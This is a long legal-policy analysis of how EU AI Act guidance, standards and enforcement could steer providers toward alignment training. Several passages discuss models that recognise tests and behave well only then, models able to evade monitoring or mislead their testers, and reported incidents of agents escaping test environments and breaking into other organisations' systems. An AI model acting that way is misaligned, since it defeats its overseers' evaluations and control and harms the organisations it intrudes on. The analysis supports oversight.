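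Biological risk is a useful comparison, because a tester can at least measure how much a model helps a person with a laboratory task. Even there, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion and that their evaluations are hard to compare. GovAI recommends that providers link each capability threshold to a named response. If providers did the same for loss of control, with alignment training as the named response, a test result would lead much more directly to a training method.

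### Substitutes for alignment training

A provider can also respond to a disappointing test result by changing who can use the model and what the model can access. Measure 4.2 lists adjusted licences and usage restrictions among the possible responses, and xAI's 2026 framework allows the company to reserve a model's full functionality for trusted partners and government agencies.

Whether such a restriction is enough depends partly on whether the provider's acceptance criterion limits the total number of harmful acts or their rate. To return to invented figures, a model that misbehaves in 0.4% of runs would do so 4,000 times in a million runs. A version without alignment training that misbehaves in 4% of runs would do so only 400 times if the provider allowed 10,000 runs. The restricted version therefore does better on the total but worse on the rate. The Code permits either criterion, provided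 the signatory can justify it.

Restricting access works better against misuse than against loss of control. Vetting customers keeps a model away from people who want to build a weapon, but a trustworthy customer can still lose control of an agent that ignores instructions. The provider would also have to limit the agent's tools and permissions, or run it in a closed environment. These restrictions lower the risk but remove much of what makes an agent worth buying, so competition may push a provider towards training even where the Code does not.

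A provider cannot fully avoid Measure 4.2 by keeping a model inside the company, because the measure also covers development and the provider's own use. Some of the most serious scenarios start inside the company, for example with a model that helps write its successor's code. OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

A provider may also claim that it needs no dedicated safety training. xAI reports that its models tend to refuse malicious requests after ordinary post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text), even without data aimed at safety. It calls this "incidental alignment", but still trains its models to resist dangerous requests. If another provider could show that its model met the limit with ordinary post-training alone, the Code would not require a separate safety stage. However,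 ordinary post-training often includes human or AI feedback, so such a provider might be using an alignment method without calling it one.

### Proving that training worked

Alignment training can satisfy Measure 4.2 only if the provider can show that it lowered the risk. In the invented example, the rate after training is 0.4% and the limit is 0.5%. With an observed rate that close to the limit, the provider needs about 11,000 independent test runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. This is feasible for short conversations, but expensive if each run occupies an agent for hours.

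More runs do not help if the tests are unlike real use. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a prompt made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. A provider that used only one format could therefore measure a rate of 0.4% even if the rate with other formats were much higher. The Code requires external validity, meaning that results should hold outside the test conditions, so the AI Office has a reason to ask how many variations the provider tried.

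The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. Suppose it does so in half of the test runs and always behaves well in those. A measured rate of 0.4% would then correspond to 0.8% in real use, which is above the stricter limit. Output monitoring has an advantage here because the provider can keep using it to check the model in real use, so a cautious provider might trust a monitor with a slightly worse test score.

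Neither safeguard offers much assurance for a model in OpenAI's third tier. By definition, monitoring cannot reliably rule out that such a model is evading human control, and a model that can evade control may also be able to mislead the people who test its training. The signatory may then be unable to show that the risk is acceptable, in which case it could not release the model under Measure 4.2.

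## How guidance and standards could name a method

The Act and the Code let the provider choose its training method and set many of the limits its own tests must meet. Other documents could narrow the choice of method without a change to the Act. The Commission explains the rules in guidelines and published answers, discusses the Code with its signatories, and can encourage a revision of it. It can also ask the European standards bodies to write a technical standard for these models.

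| Document | Who writes it | Legal force | Alignment methods so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and answers | Commission | Do not bind providers, but the Commission must normally follow its own guidelines | None recommended for Article 55 |
| Taskforce discussions | AI Office and signatories | None | None reported as expected |
| Interpretive reports | Commission | None of their own | None; the October 2026 report concerns company management |
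| The Code | Independent experts | Voluntary | Refusal training, as an optional example |
| Common rules | Commission, after a vote by member states | Binding | No rules adopted |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary, with a presumption of compliance | Current requests cover only high-risk systems |
| Common specifications | Commission, after a vote by member states | Follow them or justify an equivalent | None adopted |

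### Guidelines and published answers

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The subjects listed include the rules for high-risk systems and the prohibited practices. The duty to mitigate systemic risk is not listed, but the list is open-ended, so the Commission may issue guidelines on that duty too.

The Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the guidelines clarify who must comply and how far the obligations extend. They also add a training-compute threshold to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The criteria are that the model can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train.

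The Commission could explain the word "mitigate" in Article 55(1) in the same way, for example by writing that it expects providers to train their models against dangerous requests or explain why they have not. This guidance would not bind providers, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority. A provider could also challenge a decision that relied on the guidelines to impose a duty missing from Article 55. The Commission would find it easier to defend a request for an explanation than a rule requiring every provider to use human feedback.

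Guidelines constrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the CJEU held that an institution cannot depart from its published rules of conduct in a single case without giving reasons that respect equal treatment. A provider that used a recommended method could therefore rely on the guidelines if the Commission later objected to its choice. The guidelines would affect signatories of the Code most, because they have agreed to read its safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance.

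The European Commission gives less formal guidance in published answers on its AI Act Service Desk, a website for compliance questions. There it explains how the rules apply to AI agents. For managing agents' risks, it refers to several passages of the Code, including the example in Measure 5.1 about keeping groups of agents safe, but not the example about fine-tuning a model's behaviour. It describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. It also mentions a call for tenders for technical help with AI safety, one part of which covers testing the safety and security of agents.

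### The Signatory Taskforce

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. The European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members. The Act does not mention the Taskforce, so its discussions cannot create duties.

The GPAI taskforce's discussions could still provide evidence of what providers regard as best practice. Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions* describes the second meeting, where signatories compared ways to reduce copyright risks in model outputs, including measures during data selection, training and deployment. If they held a similar discussion about dangerous requests and every developer of a model with systemic risk described refusal training as its normal practice, the AI Office would have good evidence that these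 providers accept the method, but less evidence that they consider it the best one.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with two safety topics. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy, the AI Office explained how providers can analyse the use of their models after release to complement earlier tests and help assess systemic risks. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, links this to Measure 3.5 of the Code and reports that usage data can inform several steps of the risk assessment.

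Such data could show whether alignment training works outside the laboratory. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may be easier to catch in ordinary use. If a provider finds harmful behaviour that its tests missed, it has to revise its estimate of the risk, which may lead it to retrain the model.

The other topic was marginal-risk clauses, which some companies include in their safety frameworks. These clauses let a company go ahead with a riskier model if a competitor has already released a comparably unsafe one, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little to the danger. CADE reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin adds that the AI Office attached strict requirements on evidence and procedure.

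In the AI Office's view, a signatory could not drop its refusal training just because a competitor had released a powerful model without any. This makes it harder for weak practice to spread between companies, but it does not specify which alignment method to use. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office has not yet presented a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is less safe.

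At the meeting, the signatories learned how their future supervisor reads the Code, and a company that ignores this takes a risk. But the AI Office would still have to base any finding of a breach on the Act, so Digital Magazin's description of the meeting as one with "real teeth" overstates its legal effect.

### Interpretive reports

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a longer explanation published on 28 October 2026, covers how signatories should interpret Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for systemic risk within a company. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which requires a company to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

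The report first analyses the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rules. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a provision should have a practical effect. It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The Commission does not appear to have published a similar report on evaluations or safety mitigations. If it applied the same approach to Measure 5.1, the legal analysis would probably leave the choice of method open, as the measure's wording and purpose do. Proportionality would also count against requiring a particular method when a less burdensome one achieves the same result.

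A checklist could have more influence than the legal analysis. One item might be whether the company has trained its model to refuse help with weapons and, if not, why not. Measure 5.1 does not currently include that question, but companies preparing for an inspection would probably answer it anyway. A company without refusal training could still justify its choice, but it would have to do so in writing.

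The comparison with other industries would be harder to repeat. Banks and airlines have long experience of dividing responsibility for risk, but they have no equivalent of training a language model to behave well. The report's writers would have to rely on AI research and on what AI companies already do.

### Changing or replacing the Code

Under Article 56(8), the AI Office encourages and facilitates the review and adaptation of codes of practice, especially as standards emerge. A revised Code would be the most direct way to favour an alignment method. The drafters could restore "state-of-the-art" to Commitment 5, or they could follow the approach used for security by making refusal training the default and requiring justification for any alternative.

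Revising the Code to name a method would have limits. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the Code is meant to help providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Naming a default method and allowing equivalents would fit that purpose better than a fixed rule. A company could also refuse to sign the new version, as Meta refused to sign the first, and try to show compliance in another way.

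The Commission can no longer give a revised Code general validity. Under Article 56(6), as amended in July 2026, the Commission must assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, regularly monitor whether the code achieves its objectives, and publish its assessment of the code's adequacy.

Publication could put some pressure on the drafters. If signatories followed the Code and their models still caused serious incidents because of poor alignment, the Commission would have to publicly explain why it considered the Code adequate. The Commission could also ask for a stricter version.

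The amendments kept a stronger power. Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules for meeting Articles 53 and 55 if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. These rules are set out in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the draft, and the Commission normally cannot adopt it if a qualified majority votes against. The amendments also kept a similar fallback for the Commission in case a code on labelling AI-generated content proves inadequate.

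Common rules could name an alignment method, but the Commission would have to stay within the Act. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-65/13), a 2014 case about a European job-search network, the CJEU held that an implementing act may provide further detail but may not supplement or amend the law it implements. A rule requiring providers to train their models against certain dangerous behaviour, or achieve the same result another way, would arguably only add detail about how to mitigate a risk. A rule that allowed human feedback but excluded AI feedback would be harder to defend, since Article 55 gives no reason to distinguish between them.

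It is also unclear whether a provider could avoid the common rules by proving that it complies in another way. Article 55(2) allows "alternative adequate means" for providers that follow neither a code nor a standard, but does not mention common rules. A provider would argue that it could still use such means. The Commission could answer that binding rules would achieve little if providers could opt out of them.

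The Commission has not used this power. It would first have to find the Code inadequate, even though it endorsed the Code in 2025 and most leading developers rely on it. It has little reason to do that while it can still ask for a revision.

### Harmonised standards

Unlike the Code, a harmonised standard gives providers that follow it a presumption of compliance with the obligations it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for AI standards.

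The process starts with a standardisation request from the Commission. CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), training material for officials who work on standards, describes this request as a precondition for citing a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal. The request usually contains a formal part and a list of the documents to develop, with requirements and deadlines. Experts then draft the standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission checks the result and decides whether to publish a reference to it. The presumption of conformity depends on that publication, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains.

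No such standard is being prepared for Article 55 under the current standardisation requests. Article 40(2) of the Act provides for requests on general-purpose models "as applicable", but the request the Commission has issued for the Act concerns high-risk systems. The amendments of July 2026 require the Commission to request further standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together, but these also concern only high-risk systems.

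Even that work is late. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including asking JTC 21 to let a small group of its experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects the first harmonised standards in 2026, after which it will begin its own review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the adoption of standards for general-purpose models at August 2027 or later. Without a request, a date close to August 2027 looks optimistic.

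JTC 21 is also preparing documents that have no such legal effect. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a document that explains how the standards fit together but contains no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of compliance. A similar document that discussed alignment methods could inform companies, but they could not rely on it as proof that they comply.

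A future standard for general-purpose models might not name an alignment method either. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, which covers high-risk systems, describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", meaning they should set results and leave the technique open. A comparable standard for models might require a certain refusal rate on an agreed set of dangerous requests, which a provider could reach through human feedback, AI feedback or filters.

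But the standard's writers would need a reliable test, and such tests are scarce for risks like loss of control. Without one, they might set requirements for the development process, as the software standard for medical devices does. They could require providers to define the behaviour they want, train the model towards it, check the outcome and record each step. The standard would then include some alignment training but let providers choose the method.

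Two CJEU rulings explain the legal status of these standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked because the builder had used crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that swells. The builder sued its supplier, and the Irish courts had to consider a national standard based on a European one. In 2016 the CJEU held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it, so the CJEU can interpret it. Using the standard remained voluntary, and manufacturers could prove in other ways that their products complied.

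In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the texts were protected by copyright. In 2024 the CJEU ruled for the organisations, holding that people have an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of the law. It also noted that, in practice, anyone who contests the presumption of conformity has to show that the product does not meet the standard or that the standard itself is deficient.

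If a harmonised standard named an alignment method, under these rulings researchers and competitors could read the requirement, and the CJEU could settle what it meant. The method would still be optional, but a critic of a provider that used it would have to show that the provider had applied it badly or that the standard was poor. A provider with an unusual method would have to make its own case to the Commission. Many companies would probably choose the standard for that reason alone.

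Article 41 lets the Commission set "common specifications" in an implementing act if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. These specifications may cover general-purpose models. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of compliance, while one that does not must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

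Of these instruments, a common specification is the most likely to create a de facto requirement. If it named refusal training, a provider that didn't use it would have to explain why and would need an equally effective alternative. For a model that anyone can download and run without filters, that alternative might not exist. But the Commission can adopt a common specification only after it has requested a standard for general-purpose models and the standards bodies have failed to provide a suitable one.

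### Who decides what counts as best

Critics can object that the regulated companies would write the rule themselves. The Code defines best practice by what a small group of providers accepts. Those same companies meet in the Taskforce and can send experts to standards committees.

Suppose ten providers all use a cheap training method that works in short conversations but often fails in long ones. A university group then develops a better method that costs five times as much. The new method does not become best practice until the providers accept it, and each of them saves money by waiting. They can delay it without any secret agreement because they all have the same incentive.

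One reply is that the definition refers to the methods that "best" assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a provider cannot satisfy it by showing that a method is common or cheap. In the example, the AI Office could ask the companies for the evidence behind their view. If they had none, it could argue that they had accepted the old method because it was convenient rather than best. This reply is limited because the definition does not specify how to settle a disagreement between the providers and everyone else.

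The university's method could also count as state of the art under the Code, since that definition refers to the forefront of research and does not depend on the providers' agreement. The companies therefore cannot exclude the method from consideration, though no one is obliged to adopt it.

The providers' view is not final, because the AI Office applies the Act and can reject mitigations that leave too much risk, however many companies use them. The Act sets up a Scientific Panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and can send it a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Academics and civil-society groups may contribute to drafting codes, and independent experts wrote the current one.

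These people need enough knowledge to challenge a company's claims. In a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs praised the AI Office's staff but worried that there were too few of them. They also thought the office lacked the capacity to follow the latest AI developments, and warned that slow recruitment would send talented people to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The July 2026 amendments respond to part of this concern by requiring the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. A recital also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

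The same objection applies to standards, and the presumption of conformity may make it more serious. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant preparing a report on AI standardisation questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts in JTC 21. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard in the Official Journal, but officials who have waited years for a standard may hesitate to send it back.

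The objection therefore describes practice better than it describes the law. A provider's decision that a method is good enough is not legally binding. But providers run the largest models, hold most of the test results and know which methods they tried and abandoned, so an outsider may not learn that a better method was available.

### A public record of safety choices

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, makes a proposal that would reduce this advantage. She argues that companies present many decisions about safety as technical when they depend on judgements about values or business. The Code calls for companies to justify some of these decisions, such as the criteria for accepting a risk, but lets them decide how much to explain. Other decisions leave no record.

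Two of her examples involve alignment and come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task during a test of its abilities, the testers could not tell whether it was able to do the task. OpenAI assumed that it was and counted refusals as successes. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer. A company that counted refusals as failures could make the same model look less dangerous.

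In her second example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. She argues that better science alone cannot settle whether that was acceptable. The example suggests that at least one leading provider now relies on alignment training for more than politeness or helpfulness, which would support calling such training best practice.

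Her third example is about outside testing. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. She accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but objects that the public has to rely on good faith at all.

Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code introduce a public taxonomy listing the points in a model's life at which companies make such choices. The AI Office would own the list, which could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Companies would record their decision at each point and the principles behind it. The AI Office could then compare these records, see which positions were common and ask why one company differed from the rest. The list would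 not tell companies what to decide, and she thinks it too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so quickly.

If the list included the choice of alignment method, a company that did no alignment training would have to explain why. That would satisfy the first condition for a de facto requirement, the duty to justify an omission, without anyone naming a method. It would not satisfy the other two, because the company might have a convincing explanation, and an unconvincing one would matter only if the AI Office could act on it.

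Under this proposal, companies could still fill in the record with standard phrases, as they do in many corporate reports, and the AI Office would need staff to tell a real explanation from an empty one. Technical choices are also hard to separate from other choices. A company may choose AI feedback over human feedback because it gets better test results, because it costs less, or because it trusts its written principles more than its raters, and the people who decided may not agree on which reason mattered most.

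## What the Commission can order and what a provider must show

A provider faces serious pressure to use a common alignment method only if an authority can make it explain leaving the method out and act on a bad explanation. The Commission has been able to do both since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can ask a provider for information, test its model, request changes and impose a fine. The provider can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that this delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93, which contain most of these powers.

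### Requests for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

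Under Article 91, the AI Office can also ask about methods that a provider did not use. For example, it can ask why a company did not train its model to refuse dangerous requests, as long as the answer helps it assess compliance. The provider then has to justify the omission, which is the first condition for a de facto requirement. A vague reply is risky because an incomplete or misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as a breach of Article 55.

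The AI Office can also learn about an omission from other people. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that build systems on general-purpose models. An engineer who believes a company skipped a stage of safety training to meet a release date could report it, and the AI Office could then ask the company about it.

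### The Commission's own evaluations

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check compliance if the provider's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. When investigating a systemic risk, it does not have to request information first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

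These tests could show how much a provider relies on each safeguard. If the testers switch off the filters and the model then explains how to make a nerve agent, its training contributes little to safety. Article 92 does not mention a version of the model without safeguards, but its reference to other "appropriate technical means" gives the AI Office a reasonable basis for requesting one.

The AI Office may struggle to run many such evaluations. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, puts its staff at around 125, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a total of 140, with 40 working on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Access can also be slow. AFP reports that the EU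 needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following US export control orders, and that an EU official accepted this could happen again. The provider may have replaced the model by the time such an evaluation ends.

### Which measures the Commission can request

Article 93(1) allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request three kinds of measure:

- point (a): appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative;
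- point (b): mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- point (c): restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) does not cover Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it to make a provider fulfil its duty to mitigate systemic risk. It has to use point (b), which requires an evaluation that raises a serious concern. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists "corrective or risk-mitigation measures" as one power, but the two kinds of measure have very different conditions. Even if a provider omits a common alignment method and explains the choice badly, the Commission cannot request mitigation measures until its own evaluation raises a serious concern.

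The gap might be a drafting mistake, but a court would probably not fill it, because the legislature listed the articles by number and dealt with systemic risk separately in the next point. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, since the rule on fines covers every relevant provision of the Act.

Point (c) does not expressly require an evaluation, so the Commission could in theory restrict a model as soon as it considered this necessary and appropriate. Without an evaluation, though, it would need strong evidence of danger from another source, such as a serious incident.

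### Whether an order could name a training method

The Act does not define "mitigation measures", but the phrase can ordinarily include training, as it does in the Code's examples. The Commission could also point out that it can take a model off the market, and that asking a provider to retrain the model is a milder step.

The main obstacle is proportionality. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock farming, the CJEU held that an authority with a choice between several suitable measures must use the least onerous. If a better filter would reduce the risk enough and cost less than retraining, the Commission could not insist on retraining.

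Two competition law precedents address a company's freedom to choose how it ends an infringement. In *Automec* (1992), a former BMW dealer in Italy wanted the Commission to order BMW to resume deliveries. The EU's Court of First Instance held that where a company could end an infringement in several lawful ways, the Commission could not choose one for it. In *Magill* (1995), the CJEU upheld an order that made broadcasters license their programme listings to a rival magazine, because that was the only way to end the infringement.

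If the courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the Commission could request alignment training when no other safeguard reduced the risk enough. It could request human feedback specifically only if AI feedback and the other methods also fell short. It would struggle to prove that they did, because there is so little evidence about what each method contributes.

Legal certainty is a further problem if the Commission wants to fine a provider for not using a particular method. The CJEU held in *Könecke* (1984) that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, and Article 55 names no training method. The Commission could rely on *AC-Treuhand* (2015), where a consultancy that had helped organise cartels argued that it could not have expected a fine. The CJEU accepted that authorities may clarify broad rules case by case, as long as a company could reasonably foresee the result, with legal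 advice if necessary. A provider whose model gives detailed help with weapons could foresee a fine under the word "mitigate", but a provider whose model performs well in tests could hardly foresee one for having trained it in an unusual way.

The Commission also has a practical reason not to name a method. If it requested another round of training on human feedback, the provider could fulfil the request and still have a dangerous model. The provider would remain responsible for finding a method that worked if the Commission instead requested that the model resist a specified set of attacks.

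The Commission's approach to online platforms suggests how specific its demands on AI providers might be. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists types of measures they could use. In December 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had not done enough about scam advertisements. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission found that Meta lacked "proportionate, reasonable, and effective" measures and that the risk had barely changed across four annual reports. The Associated Press report *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, published by WPXI, adds that the Commission wanted stronger checks on who is behind an advertisement and easier ways to report scams.

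These requests describe what the safeguards should do and leave the choice of technology to Meta. A comparable request to a model provider might be to make the model refuse help with weapons even when its filters fail. That would be close to requiring alignment training, but the provider could choose the method. The findings are preliminary, and Meta rejects them. The Commission opened the proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this stage.

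### Commitments that become binding

A specific method could become legally binding more easily if the provider proposed it. Under Article 93(3), a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to implement mitigation measures during the structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A provider that wants to end a case quickly has reason to offer something officials already recognise, such as refusal training. The legal limits on what the Commission may impose would protect the provider less if it made such an offer. In *Alrosa* (2010), the CJEU held that companies that offer commitments in competition cases accept that these may go further than what the Commission could have ordered. It also held that the Commission does not have to look for milder solutions that no one has offered. If the courts treat Article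 93(3) the same way, a provider that had committed to a particular training method could not easily argue later that a filter would have been enough.

Such a decision would bind only the provider that made the offer, although others would probably read it as a sign of what the AI Office accepts. The penalty for breaking a commitment is less clear. The Act allows a fine for ignoring a measure the Commission requested, but does not separately mention commitments a provider volunteered. The Commission might have to show a breach of Article 55, or reopen the case and request the measure, before it could fine a provider for breaking one.

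### Fines and review by the courts

Article 101 limits fines to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, mishandling a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. It must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and give the provider a chance to respond to preliminary findings. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made under Article 93 or a code of practice.

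The fault requirement matters where the law is unclear, because a provider could argue that it chose its safeguards carefully on a reasonable reading of Article 55 and so was not negligent. That defence would be harder to use if the provider had refused a specific measure the Commission requested.

A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. They review other decisions only for legality. A provider could probably also challenge a request under Article 93, because ignoring one can lead to a fine. A challenged decision stays in effect unless the court separately orders its suspension.

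The judges would review the Commission's technical assessment rather than redo it. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the CJEU allowed the Commission some discretion over complex assessments but required the courts to check that its evidence was accurate, reliable, consistent and sufficient to support its conclusions. A provider could therefore challenge the AI Office's tests, for example by arguing that the prompts were unlike any that real users write. If the case depended on whether the provider's own evaluations were up to date, the judges would also have to decide what "state of the art" means in Article 55.

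### What a signatory must record

A signatory has to explain much of its approach before the AI Office asks. It must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Measure 7.2, as Zacherl reproduces it, requires the signatory to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

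Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to describe every safety mitigation it has implemented, how each fulfils Measure 5.1, and what its limitations are. The signatory must also compare the model's risks when the mitigations are in place with its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities. The AI Office receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation and can ask for more, so it can check whether the model's answers match the signatory's description.

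This covers the mitigations that a signatory uses, but the report can still reveal one that it leaves out. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe the model's training method and how it differs from that of the signatory's other models on the market. A company that had trained its previous models to refuse dangerous requests, and then stopped, would have to mention the change.

Under Measure 10.1, the records that a signatory must supply on request include the justifications for the methods it relies on and the "key decisions" in its risk management. A decision not to use a method that most competitors use could well be a key decision, but the Code does not define the term, so a signatory could disagree. A signatory might also have relied on filters from the start and never made a separate decision about refusal training.

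The Code sets no default alignment method that signatories must either use or justify not using. A signatory therefore complies with the Code if it shows in its report that its filters and access limits keep the risk acceptable.

### What a non-signatory must show

A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no duty to write a Model Report, but Article 55(2) still requires it to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such companies should report their measures to the AI Office and show that they are adequate, effective and proportionate. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code.

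In a gap analysis, even a company that rejected the Code would have to compare its safeguards with the optional examples in Measure 5.1. Lacking refusal training would not strictly be a gap, but a cautious lawyer would probably explain it anyway. A non-signatory might therefore defend the omission more fully in writing than a signatory, which only has to justify the methods it uses.

According to the guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Mätzler similarly concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to cover the subject matter of its three chapters in another way.

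The duty to explain is different from the burden of proof. To fine a company, the Commission has to prove the infringement, whether or not the company has signed the Code of Practice. The CJEU put the burden of proof on the organisation in the Bulgarian tax agency case, but that was a claim for damages under the GDPR.

But the word "demonstrate" may give the Commission an easier case against a non-signatory. It could argue that a company breaches Article 55(2) simply by failing to show adequate means of compliance, even if no one can prove that its model is dangerous. The company would reply that Article 55(2) only explains how to show compliance with the four duties and does not add a fifth, and no court has decided the point.

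### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he represents model providers who saw the process first-hand. He reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the separate rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but may not answer it falsely. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a provider that relied on the milder rule and ignored the request would risk a fine.

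Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. The Commission has not named the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese companies and notes that a request is not a finding of infringement.

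In October the press reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after several of their agents had escaped from test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had entered the systems of three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office thought the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October reports may partly describe those earlier requests.

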